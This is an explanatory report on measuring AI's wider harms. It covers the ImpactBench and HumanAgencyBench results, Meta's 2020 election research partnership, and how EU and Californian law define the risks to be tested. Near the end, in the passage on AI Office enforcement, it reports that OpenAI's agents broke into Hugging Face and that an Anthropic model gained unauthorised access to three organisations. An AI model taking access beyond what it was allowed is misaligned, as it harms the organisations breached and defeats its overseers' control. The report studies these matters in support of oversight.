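An expert first names a behaviour, such as making a decision that the user should make. The researchers had Claude Opus 5 turn each submission or existing benchmark into precise definitions, called metrics, which the researchers then corrected, merged or removed. They marked each metric as positive or negative. A model passes a positive metric if it shows the good behaviour and a negative one if it avoids the bad behaviour, so a higher score is always better. There are 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks, 460 positive and 349 negative.

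For each metric, another AI model wrote three situations, each with a teenage and an adult version. For example, a learner who can't choose between a design course and a programming course might ask the AI to decide. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user for up to six turns, with private instructions to provoke a failure. The learner might mention at the third turn that the enrolment deadline is close. Every tested model faces the same kind of pressure at the same point, but the user's exact words depend on the model's earlier replies.

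GPT-5.6 Luna then judged whether the behaviour had occurred in each conversation, without being told whether it counted as good or bad. With six conversations per metric and ten models, the total was 48,540.

### Weak support for learning

The models showed desirable behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided harmful behaviour in 53.1%. Their scores varied much more for avoiding harm (29.8% to 68.4%) than for being helpful (59.2% to 75.1%). The simulated users were trying to make the models fail, so these figures don't measure how often models misbehave in ordinary use.

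Learning and skill development was the weakest of 14 areas, at 45.9% on positive metrics and 16.3% on negative ones. In one conversation, a student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis statement and an outline. The model first asked for the student's own ideas, but under pressure it wrote the whole essay, "ready to paste in". It later refused one kind of academic dishonesty, inventing citations, but it had already done the student's thinking.

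Tests of forbidden requests would miss this, because helping with an essay is normally allowed. The problem also extends beyond one company's models. On the metrics for cognitive offloading (letting an AI do one's thinking), each of the ten models avoided the harmful behaviours in fewer than 30% of conversations. A student who switched to another of these models would probably get similar help.

Some of the low scores may reflect faults in the benchmark. On seven negative metrics about intruding on a user's planning, every model failed all 420 conversations. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues want to check how those metrics are defined before blaming the models.

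### How far experts agreed with the judge

Nineteen outside experts reviewed 162 conversations covering 18 metrics. The AI judge agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3% of reviewed cases. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, which Cohen's kappa corrects for:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

If two people each pass half of the conversations at random, they will agree 50% of the time. Kappa is then (0.833 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5, or about 0.667, the value the researchers report. The judge's agreement was therefore two thirds of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

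That is a decent result, but only 36 of the 162 conversations had more than one expert reviewer, and those covered just four metrics. On one of the four, whether a model builds up a learner's understanding in steps, pairs of experts chose the same verdict (pass, borderline or fail) only 44.4% of the time, little better than chance. Some reviewers pointed out that a model can give step-by-step instructions without helping anyone to reason. So experts may disagree most about the area where models score worst, and the 16.3% is better evidence that models are generally weak there than of how weak they are.

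The models used as the judge and the simulated user were also among the ten tested, and they came second and third on the positive metrics. The researchers had Luna judge 240 conversations three times each, and it gave the same verdict all three times on 82.5% of them. This shows Luna is fairly consistent, but a consistent judge could still favour its own style.

### HumanAgencyBench

An earlier benchmark, *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025), has a better check on this problem. It tested 25 models on six behaviours that support human agency, which it defines as a person's capacity to shape their future by acting on purpose. The behaviours are asking clarifying questions, respecting the user's values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning, and keeping social boundaries. Each model answered 500 single messages per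 behaviour, and OpenAI's o3 scored each answer by starting at ten and deducting points.

Sturgeon and colleagues had three other AI models re-mark the answers from 20 of the tested models, and the rankings hardly changed. They also recruited 468 people to rate 900 answers. o3's scores were closer to the people's average than a typical person's scores were to the average of the other raters.

Anthropic's models gave the most support for agency overall but the least for users' values. The tests of support for users' values used odd ones, such as caring deeply about palindromes, and checked whether the model respected them or steered the user towards something more conventional, like money. On social boundaries, several Claude 3.5 models scored about 90%, while the Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. Outsiders who rerun the same test on each new model can catch a drop like this even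 if the developer isn't looking for it.

Learning scores were low here too, averaging 33.5%, but the two benchmarks can test different things under that name. In HumanAgencyBench, the user asks for guidance without the answer, so a model that gives the answer ignores the request. In the ImpactBench essay conversation, the student wanted the finished work, so a model could pass only by refusing or pushing back. Many people would want that for a 14-year-old, but fewer would for an adult who doesn't want to learn to write essays. ImpactBench includes its own version of HumanAgencyBench, along with many other judgments about what is good for people.

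### Who decides what counts most

To rank the models, somebody has to decide how much each metric counts. In the main results, every conversation counts equally, so a benchmark with many metrics has more influence. Two sources, the KORA benchmark on child safety and a list of chatbot harms from Stanford University, supply 183 of the 349 negative metrics. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also calculated scores in which every benchmark counts equally. The top five models on avoiding harm were the same, but their order changed:

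| Model | Each conversation counts equally | Each benchmark counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.4% (1st) | 63.3% (1st) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.3% (2nd) | 58.5% (4th) |
| Grok 4.6 | 64.3% (3rd) | 58.6% (3rd) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.6% (4th) | 59.3% (2nd) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.8% (5th) | 55.9% (5th) |

Weighting the benchmarks equally is no more neutral, because two of them have only one negative metric, and each of those metrics then counts as much as all 109 from Stanford.

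The choice affects the grades the public sees. The project's website gives each model an "AI Nutrition Label" with letter grades, and Luna's overall grade is B− (0.71) while Claude Sonnet 5's is C+ (0.69). If every benchmark counted equally, the average of the positive and negative scores would be 65.4% for both models. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* says the team imposes no single weighting and names no best model. Publishing an overall grade is hard to reconcile with that position, since many parents will look only at that grade.

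Large differences between models appear under either method, and DeepSeek V4 Flash ranks last under both. But no formula can decide every close ranking. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats the metrics as voters and the models as candidates. In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule has every property people would want for all possible sets of votes. Majority voting can still produce a sensible ranking if voters' preferences follow certain patterns. Most of ImpactBench's component benchmarks rank the models broadly similarly, but models that did well elsewhere tended to do worse on the positive financial metrics.

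One solution is to let readers set the weights and recalculate the ranking, as some leaderboards described in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) do. In *A Theoretical Framework for Adaptive Utility-Weighted Benchmarking*, Waggoner (2026) proposes basing the weights on the trade-offs that different groups are willing to make. For example, a school might care most about learning, and a helpline about emotional dependence.

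Developers make the same kind of decision when they define their own dimensions, usually without showing how other choices would change the results. Moving the decision to a university helps, even though it is still subjective, because the researchers publish the metrics, transcripts and verdicts, so a critic who dislikes their weights can try others.

### Who can propose a metric, and who pays

Clinicians, teachers and people with relevant experience can propose metrics through an online form. According to MIT Media Lab's *Open Submission*, they must define the behaviour, cite evidence that it affects wellbeing, supply messages that might provoke it, and write instructions for an AI judge. They can't withdraw a proposal later. *Reading the Label on AI* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that users of the website can also flag results that don't match their experience. The project team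 checks every submission and turns it into metrics, so the public can suggest what to measure but the team decides.

The form has a more basic restriction, which is that a judge must be able to answer yes or no to whether a behaviour is present in a model's response. An economist worried about trainee accountants could not enter that concern, because the model drafts the accounts correctly and the harm is that the firm never advertises the trainee job. ImpactBench has a career and finance area, but its metrics cover problems such as missing warnings in financial information and biased salary recommendations. No metric measures changes in a labour market, or whether an engineering office can still check its own bridges. ImpactBench therefore leaves out the same harms as the companies' lists, even though the people who wrote it had no product to sell.

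Google.org, Google's charitable arm, supports the project. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, supported the October 2025 workshop of 80 experts where the project began. MIT Media Lab calls the benchmark independent because researchers, not the companies that build the models, carry out the evaluations. There is no sign that Google.org's support improved Google's scores, since both Google models finished in the lower half of the ranking and the paper uses Gemini 3.7 Flash as one of its main examples of bad behaviour. A funder could still influence which subjects researchers take up next.

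ImpactBench is still more independent than a benchmark that a developer builds with outside advisers. OpenAI worked with more than 80 licensed mental health experts on the benchmark described in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), but that benchmark is OpenAI's own project.

### Users who never change

Claude Sonnet 5 plays the student in conversations that each start afresh and end after at most six turns, so the test can't show whether a real student would be less able to plan an essay a month later. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues accept that their method cannot capture dependency, changes of belief or loss of skill over time. They plan to test much longer conversations, which should catch models whose behaviour gets worse under sustained pressure. But if a simulated user appeared to lose a skill after 500 conversations, that would only reflect assumptions about how people lose skills,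 whether they came from the designers or from the model.

Simulated users can be poor substitutes for real ones even within one conversation. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared them with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail tasks. Tests with simulated users understated AI agents' performance on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulated users were the poorest match for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. People who feel lonely or desperate are presumably harder to simulate than people who are shopping.

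Experts on the ImpactBench team rated 81.4% of a sample of conversations as somewhat or very realistic. These ratings can't show whether a real teenager would have said the same things or given up at the same point.

### Behaviour as an early warning

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues call their metrics proxies, and say that a model can pass a metric on agency without making anyone more independent. They argue for measuring behaviour anyway because developers need something they can test before people come to harm. The Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, argues that strong evidence about social media arrived only after a generation had grown up with it.

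The case for ImpactBench is fairly convincing on learning. Its learning metrics penalise models that simply do the student's work, and in the Turkish school trial, the tutor that gave answers was the one that harmed learning. A low score on these metrics is therefore already a reason to worry.

ImpactBench is less convincing for emotional dependence. In OpenAI's trial with MIT, the type of conversation people had with the chatbot had no detectable effect on their dependence. Some of ImpactBench's expert reviewers also questioned whether feeling close to an AI is always harmful. A developer that trained its model to avoid pet names would get a better score, but its users might be no less dependent.

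Public tests make this more likely, because developers can train on them. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) counts deliberate training on a benchmark's data as a way to manipulate its ranking. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues want developers to use failures on autonomy and learning in training, but Sturgeon and colleagues warn them not to treat HumanAgencyBench scores as a target. Training on the scores makes sense only once researchers know that better scores lead to better outcomes.

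Comparing the ten models' scores with how their users fare would be cheap but would provide only weak evidence. People choose their own models, so differences between users could affect the results, and with only ten models a correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant. A year-long removal test in schools would be better. It would randomly assign students to one of two versions of the same model that differ mainly in how readily they do the work for students. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest trials of this kind in education.

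The results would also help set the weights. If one behaviour lowered students' exam marks by a fifth and another had no effect on them, the first should count for more. Trials can't settle how much a lost skill matters compared with loneliness, and neither clinicians nor AI researchers have a special right to decide that for everyone else.

An employer could run a similar trial with whole offices. Some engineers would get a version that makes them attempt each load calculation first, and others would get one that just gives them the answer. A few years later, both groups would check a bridge by hand.

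## Meta's 2020 election studies with outside academics

ImpactBench's researchers chose their own questions, but they studied conversations with simulated users. During the 2020 American presidential election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let outside academics run experiments on tens of thousands of real users. AI developers could copy this arrangement by giving outsiders data and help to study possible harms to society.

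### Who controlled what

Researchers inside Meta approached two professors, Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, and 15 more academics joined them. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, the academics proposed the questions and the study designs. Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons.

Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project as its independent rapporteur. In the interview *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023), he says that Meta paid for the studies but the academics took no money from the company. Meta also kept the raw data on individual users. The academics could check the code and watch Meta's researchers run it on a shared screen, but could not analyse the raw data on their own computers.

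The academics preregistered each analysis by filing a public plan before any data were available, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result afterwards. The lead academics had the final say over the text of each paper, and Meta could not block publication.

### Four experiments

Three experiments changed what people saw on Facebook between 24 September and 23 December 2020. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that showed some users the newest posts first instead of in the order chosen by Meta's algorithm. These users spent about a fifth less time on Facebook. They saw 43% less uncivil content but 69% more content from untrustworthy sources, which had made up 2.6% of the average feed. There was no significant change in their political knowledge or in their affective polarisation, which is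 the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one.

*Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), by the same lead authors, removed all reshared posts from some users' feeds. This cut the political news in those feeds by more than half, including news from reliable sources. Polarisation did not change significantly, but participants' knowledge of recent news was about 0.07 standard deviations lower.

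*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which researchers showed some users fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Such posts fell from 53.7% to 36.2% of what these users saw. Among 23,377 participants, the change had no measurable effect on polarisation, belief in false claims or six other sets of attitudes.

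*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports the fourth experiment, which included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers paid some participants $150 to leave one of the two platforms for the six weeks before the election. They paid a control group $25 to leave for one week, so the experiment measured the effect of five extra weeks away.

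People who left Facebook became worse at recognising recent news events, by 0.098 standard deviations, or a little under a fifth of the gap between college graduates and others. They may have become slightly better at telling true stories from false ones, but that result was not statistically significant. An overall knowledge score that combined the two measures barely changed. A single score for "public knowledge" could likewise hide opposite effects of chatbots.

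Affective polarisation fell by 0.031 standard deviations among those who left Facebook and 0.030 among those who left Instagram. Neither fall was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested, and they describe the effects as close to zero. They also cite an estimate that affective polarisation in the United States has grown by an average of 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978, so a fall of 0.031 equals about a year and a half of growth. If the effect is real, it would matter for a country over a decade, even though it is small for one person over five weeks.

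### From one user to a whole society

When the results came out, Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that they added to evidence that the key features of Meta's platforms do not by themselves cause harmful polarisation. The experiments cannot settle that question, because they changed the feeds of only a tiny share of the 231 million monthly Facebook users in the United States.

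One reason is spillover, where treating one person affects another. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, point out that someone with a chronological feed still sees posts that friends found through the algorithm and shared. The algorithm also partly shapes those friends' opinions.

A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a change to the feed moves a person's polarisation directly by d, and that people also move by a fraction s of any average change among those around them. In an experiment almost nobody's friends are in the treated group, so researchers measure only d. If the whole country gets the new feed, everyone moves by the same total amount T, where

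T = d + sT, so T = d ÷ (1 − s).

If the direct effect is 0.03, the total is 0.06 when s = 0.5 and 0.15 when s = 0.8, which is five times what the experiment would find. Nobody knows the real value of s, and other reactions could shrink the total. For example, people who see less partisan content on Facebook might look for it on television.

Politicians and news outlets also respond to what most users see. A candidate who gains attention by insulting opponents has no reason to stop just because a tiny share of voters have a different feed. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite a study that found a 23% rise in incivility among American politicians and attributed it partly to the approval their uncivil tweets received. People in every group of an experiment hear those politicians, just as everyone in a chatbot trial faces the same job market.

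The experiments also took something away from people who had used Facebook for years, and opinions that had already become polarised might have stayed that way. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to asking long-term users of the language app Duolingo to stop for a week. They would still speak the language, but that wouldn't show that the app had taught them nothing.

Both groups in the deactivation experiment had used Facebook for years. For a fair comparison, researchers would have needed people who had never joined, and by 2020 those people were unusual. This problem is less serious for a test that takes AI away and measures people's skill without it, if the test also includes people who never had AI.

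In a blog post, tecunningham (2023) guesses that the total effect of social media on society is 10 to 20 times what the three feed experiments would measure, because the experiments were short, left participants' friends untreated and only modestly changed what participants saw. The experiments found effects below 0.03 standard deviations, so the total could be as high as 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations. American polarisation has risen by about 1.1 standard deviations since 1978.

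The same post gives good reasons to think social media is not the main cause of polarisation. Polarisation had been rising for about 20 years before social media existed. Between 1996 and 2012, it rose most among the groups least likely to use the internet, and it has not risen similarly in many other countries. These arguments rely on long records covering whole populations, and they are better evidence about the cause of a slow national trend than the experiments are.

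The experiments did show that three plausible changes to the feed would not quickly make individual users less hostile to the other party, and that removing reshares has a drawback. To study effects on groups, Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend assigning whole networks of friends and family to the same condition, and combining experiments with observational data and models of how behaviour spreads. They knew of no social media trial that had assigned whole networks this way. AI developers may find this easier, since they could introduce a feature office by office or school by school.

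### "Independence by permission"

Wagner spent more than 500 hours in the project's meetings and interviewed 41 people about it. He judged the research rigorous and trustworthy, but did not think other companies and universities should copy the arrangement. He concluded that Meta had given the academics "independence by permission".

Some of the limits were on what the academics could study. Early on, some wanted to invent new features that might reduce polarisation and test them on Facebook. Meta refused, so they tested only simpler changes, such as a chronological feed. In another case, academics asked for data on who follows whom and were told no. After *Science* had accepted their paper, a Meta researcher said that network data would have been possible and that another team on the project was using some. Wagner could not tell whether this was a misunderstanding. Former employees told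 him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information.

Meta also influenced which results the public saw first. Its researchers told Wagner that they expected the feed experiments to show the smallest effects, and they recommended finishing those papers first. Experiments are quicker to analyse, which could explain this innocently, and the academics agreed to the order. But the first headlines were mostly about Facebook not changing people's minds. *Science* objected to Clegg's interpretation of the results, and Wagner agreed with the journal.

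An AI developer could do the same without breaking any promise to its academic partners. For example, OpenAI could invite economists to study how ChatGPT affects junior hiring, pay for the work and let them publish whatever they find, but suggest starting with a three-month trial. Hardly any firm would have time to change its hiring in that period.

### Emergency changes during the study

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues raised a problem with the feed-ranking experiment in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (September 2024). Around the election, Meta made 63 emergency changes, known as "break-glass" measures, to Facebook's algorithm, partly to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The control group was using that algorithm, so the baseline changed during the experiment. Guess and colleagues did not report the changes in their paper.

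Using a different set of Meta's data, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% from 3 November 2020 to early March 2021. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% fall, affected only the algorithmic feed and applied throughout the experiment, the usual algorithm would have shown about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed. But the changes could have applied for only 51 of the experiment's 91 days, which brings the estimate closer to 32%. This correction is rough because the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently, but it suggests that the usual algorithm still showed less of it than a chronological feed, though by a smaller margin than Guess and colleagues found.

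Guess and colleagues replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm in use at the time, and that their paper had warned that a different algorithm might give different results. They said their overall conclusions stood. Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports that Meta told the editor of *Science* it had been forthcoming about the measures. Wagner said Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the research team had not discussed them much.

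Outsiders still cannot fully settle the matter. Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, says that a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped write describes only 12 of the 63 break-glass measures. Meta switched some of those off in late November or December and back on after the 6 January attack on the Capitol.

Preregistration did not prevent this, because it commits researchers to a plan but leaves the company free to change its product. The problem would be worse with chatbots. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 between July and November 2026, so a one-year study of Claude's users would need a dated record of every change to the model, its instructions and its filters.

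### Experiments without the company's help

Researchers have since found ways to alter feeds without the platform's permission. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used a browser extension to reorder posts on X, formerly Twitter, as people read them. The Decoder reports that 1,256 people took part during the 2024 election campaign. Seeing fewer hostile and antidemocratic posts made participants feel less negative about the other party, and seeing more had the opposite effect. The shift was about as large as the change in such feelings across the country over three years.

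This does not contradict the Meta studies, because the researchers targeted hostile posts instead of everything from like-minded sources. Working without the company let them test the kind of new intervention that Meta had ruled out. A similar extension could make a chatbot give hints instead of answers to students who use it in a browser. But it would not provide records of how millions of other people use the chatbot.

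### A legal right to data

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a way to obtain such records even if the company would not share them voluntarily. Article 40 covers online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, which means they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which checks that they are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data safe. The company can ask the regulator to amend a request if it does not have the data, or if sharing the data would endanger security or trade secrets, but the regulator decides whether to make the change.

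The detailed rules for requesting non-public data took effect on 29 October 2025. Researchers have a separate right to data that are already public, but companies have resisted giving them even those data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

Article 40 would have removed some of Wagner's objections, since Meta would not have chosen the academics' questions or the order of their papers. But it only gives researchers a right to data, which could include the results of tests a company has already run. They could not make the company run a new experiment, such as giving half its users a different feed.

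The Act also covers AI services unevenly. It applies to AI features within a designated service, such as the summaries in Google Search, but a standalone chatbot comes under Article 40 only if the Commission designates it too. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, well over the threshold for designation. But a designation based on search might not cover the essays and spreadsheets that people ask ChatGPT to produce. An accountancy firm's use of Claude through a business account is even further from what the Act was written to cover.

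Most proposals for access to chatbot records depend on users' consent. Fan's plan, for example, would link consenting users' usage records to independent tests of their skills. Researchers can also ask volunteers to download and donate their chat histories, which requires nothing new from the developer. Both methods miss people who don't volunteer, and neither reveals what the company has changed.

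Wagner's suggestions for social media would help fill that gap if lawmakers extended them to AI. He wants researchers to have the raw data, with better privacy protections, and wants the law to protect employees who tell outsiders how the systems work. Bagchi and colleagues call for companies to consistently disclose major changes to their algorithms.

A broader right of access would also have to cover more research purposes. Article 40 gives researchers access to non-public data only for studying the systemic risks that the Act describes, which include harm to elections, public debate and mental wellbeing. A historian worried that chatbots spread the same errors to everyone might qualify, but an economist studying job losses among trainee accountants would have a much harder time, because the Act does not list job losses among those risks.

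## How European and Californian law define the risks to be tested

The Digital Services Act gives researchers non-public data only for studying the risks it lists. Definitions matter just as much in AI testing laws, because a developer required to assess "systemic" or "catastrophic" risk has to work out what the term covers and may ignore everything else. The European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk broadly enough to include some slow harms, while California's main AI safety law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), defines catastrophic risk in a way that excludes almost all of them.

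### "The society as a whole"

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category meant for the most advanced models. A model normally belongs in this category if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

The European Commission's *Article 3* gives the Act's definition of a systemic risk. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights "or the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread widely through the firms and products that use the models. A general fall in trainee hiring could meet both conditions. The Future of Life Institute's *Recital 110* reproduces the Act's explanation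 of systemic risk, an open-ended list that includes harm to "democratic processes, public and economic security" and the spread of false content.

The obstacle is that the risk must also be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models, meaning capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. Suppose an accountancy firm stops hiring trainees in 2028 because of a model released in 2026. By then, many cheap models can draft routine accounts, so the developer can argue that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. The threshold rises as the most advanced models improve, but a slow harm may come mostly from the ordinary models that firms have used for years.

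A regulator could answer that each new model lets firms automate more kinds of work. But the experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code urged the Commission to announce that the duties apply only to risks specific to frontier models, and they assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to comply.

### Four compulsory risks and a longer list

That code is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Companies can sign it voluntarily to help show that they comply with the Act, though the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* notes that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

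The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* has the full text of the relevant part. Every signatory must assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Harmful manipulation is the closest of these risks to a gradual harm, but it is defined as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", so an unintended error that a model repeats to millions of people would not count.

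Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. They first list possible risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, drawing on examples in the Code such as public mental health, economic security, democratic processes and false content. They then consider the nature of each risk and decide which ones are systemic.

The Code lists six characteristics to help with that decision. Slow harms fit four of them fairly well, since they can grow with a model's capabilities, grow with its reach, set off other harms, and be hard to reverse. They don't fit the other two, because they are not "high velocity" and don't come from a small number of people or events causing disproportionate damage. A risk does not need all six, so the Code is more open to slow harms than OpenAI's 2025 framework, which required a risk to be "instantaneous or irremediable".

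The company then analyses each risk it has identified. It gathers outside information, which can include forecasts and surveys of affected people, and it tests the model. It also works out how the harm might happen and estimates the harm's probability and severity. The estimate can be a number or just a word such as "moderate".

Finally, the company decides whether the risk is acceptable, and it may release the model only if it is. For the four compulsory risks, the company must set measurable thresholds based on what a model can do. For any other risk, it may use different criteria if such thresholds are unsuitable, so it can't exclude job losses just because no single test score tracks them.

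The Code's timetable is poorly suited to testing for slow harms before a model's release, but works better afterwards. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations, which is far too short for a removal test on people who have used a model for six months. After release, companies must generally update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, and an update could include results from a longer trial.

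A company can also skip outside testing for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks and pose no materially different risks that the company can foresee. The criteria do not mention the number of users, so a free model that is no more capable than its paid predecessor might qualify and still do far more to change how a country's students learn.

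### Whether the three harms would qualify

The phrase "economic security" is the most promising basis for covering labour displacement, but EU officials often use it to refer to dependence on foreign suppliers and pressure from hostile states, not secure jobs. "Society as a whole" is a safer basis. A sudden loss of office jobs after the release of a much stronger model would have a good chance of qualifying as a risk to be tested. A developer could more easily defend leaving out a slow decline in junior hiring that began with older models.

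The Code does not mention institutional deskilling, so deskilling would have to qualify through its consequences. Engineers who can't check a bridge might create a risk to "critical sectors or infrastructure", and doctors who miss tumours might create a risk to public health. The harm is also hard to reverse. But the systemic risk rules would not apply to the software in the Polish colonoscopy study, because it was a specialised tool, not a general-purpose model.

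The Code partly covers epistemic degradation. Besides false content and democratic processes, it lists a model's tendency to "hallucinate" as a possible source of systemic risk. This would help with errors that many people share, but it would do little about a narrowing of ideas. In the experiment where writers who used GPT-4 produced better stories that resembled one another, for example, none of the stories contained false content.

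In each case the company makes the initial decision. It must explain to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, how it looked for risks to society, so an official could ask why it had dropped job losses from its list. But the company has to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk. The AI Office could therefore hold an assessment of a slow harm without outside researchers knowing about it.

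Companies' documents give most prominence to the four compulsory risks. A framework in METR's *Safety Security Framework* (2025) calls them the "four primary risk categories" and adds a process for identifying others. Anthropic's recent system cards similarly emphasize the four.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can now examine models, restrict access to them, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives the date as 1 September and says the requests went to more than 30 companies and covered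 safety, security and copyright.

The AI Office's best-known information requests concern sudden events. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and over the summer an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the AI Office wrote to both companies because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models are used". The AI Office was investigating the break-ins, but records of how people use models would also be valuable for studying gradual harm.

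It also has few people to investigate anything else. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. The experts who led the drafting had recommended 100 for the AI safety unit. A small office will naturally deal with an urgent incident, such as a break-in, before it investigates a gradual harm, such as engineers forgetting how to check bridges.

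### A single incident in California

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to summarise their assessments of that risk when they release a new frontier model. They can include the summary in a system card, so the law's definition of catastrophic risk affects what goes into the card.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of the Californian law, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts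 to a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft.

If 100,000 young people lost jobs paying $40,000 a year to AI, their lost pay would total $4 billion a year, four times the threshold for property damage. This would still not meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, because lost pay is probably not damage to property, thousands of separate hiring decisions are not a single incident, and drafting accounts is not one of the three listed behaviours. SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it has no such rule for statements about jobs.

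An earlier draft of California's law left slightly more room for gradual harm. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, it covered damage from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". A course of conduct can last for years, though the draft still required a dangerous capability.

SB 53 also requires a state department to annually review three definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers. The department does not have to review the definition of catastrophic risk, so the state has no regular occasion to ask whether the law covers the right harms.

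Lawmakers are now trying to change that definition. Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) reports that Assembly Bill 1, introduced in December 2026, would lower the threshold from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. The change would cover many smaller accidents but no slow harms, because the definition would still require an event. In November, the state government had proposed mandatory baseline standards, wider incident reporting and the power to shut down dangerous models. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) justifies these proposals by citing the growing risk of catastrophic events, and lists workers as a separate area of AI law.

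California's choices matter elsewhere because New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. A draft federal bill would override state laws on AI model development for three years, but Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) says nobody has formally introduced it.

### Filling in an incident report for a lost job

Both laws require developers to report certain incidents to the government. This suits a harm like the Hugging Face attack, which had a date, a victim and a traceable sequence of events, but reporting can fail even in such cases. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. It is unclear whether California law required OpenAI to report the attack.

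Under the EU's Code, an incident report must include the start and end dates, the harm, the victim or affected group, the chain of events, the model involved, and the outputs that led to the incident. Many of these details would be hard to give for the accountancy firm that now hires five trainees a year instead of twenty. The start date might be the day the firm first used AI, the day a partner cut the budget, or the day the firm would have advertised the other fifteen jobs. There is no end date. Nobody can name the fifteen people who would have been hired, although the report could perhaps give "would-be trainee accountants" as the affected group. The outputs that led to the harm are thousands of correct accounts, produced by three companies' models.

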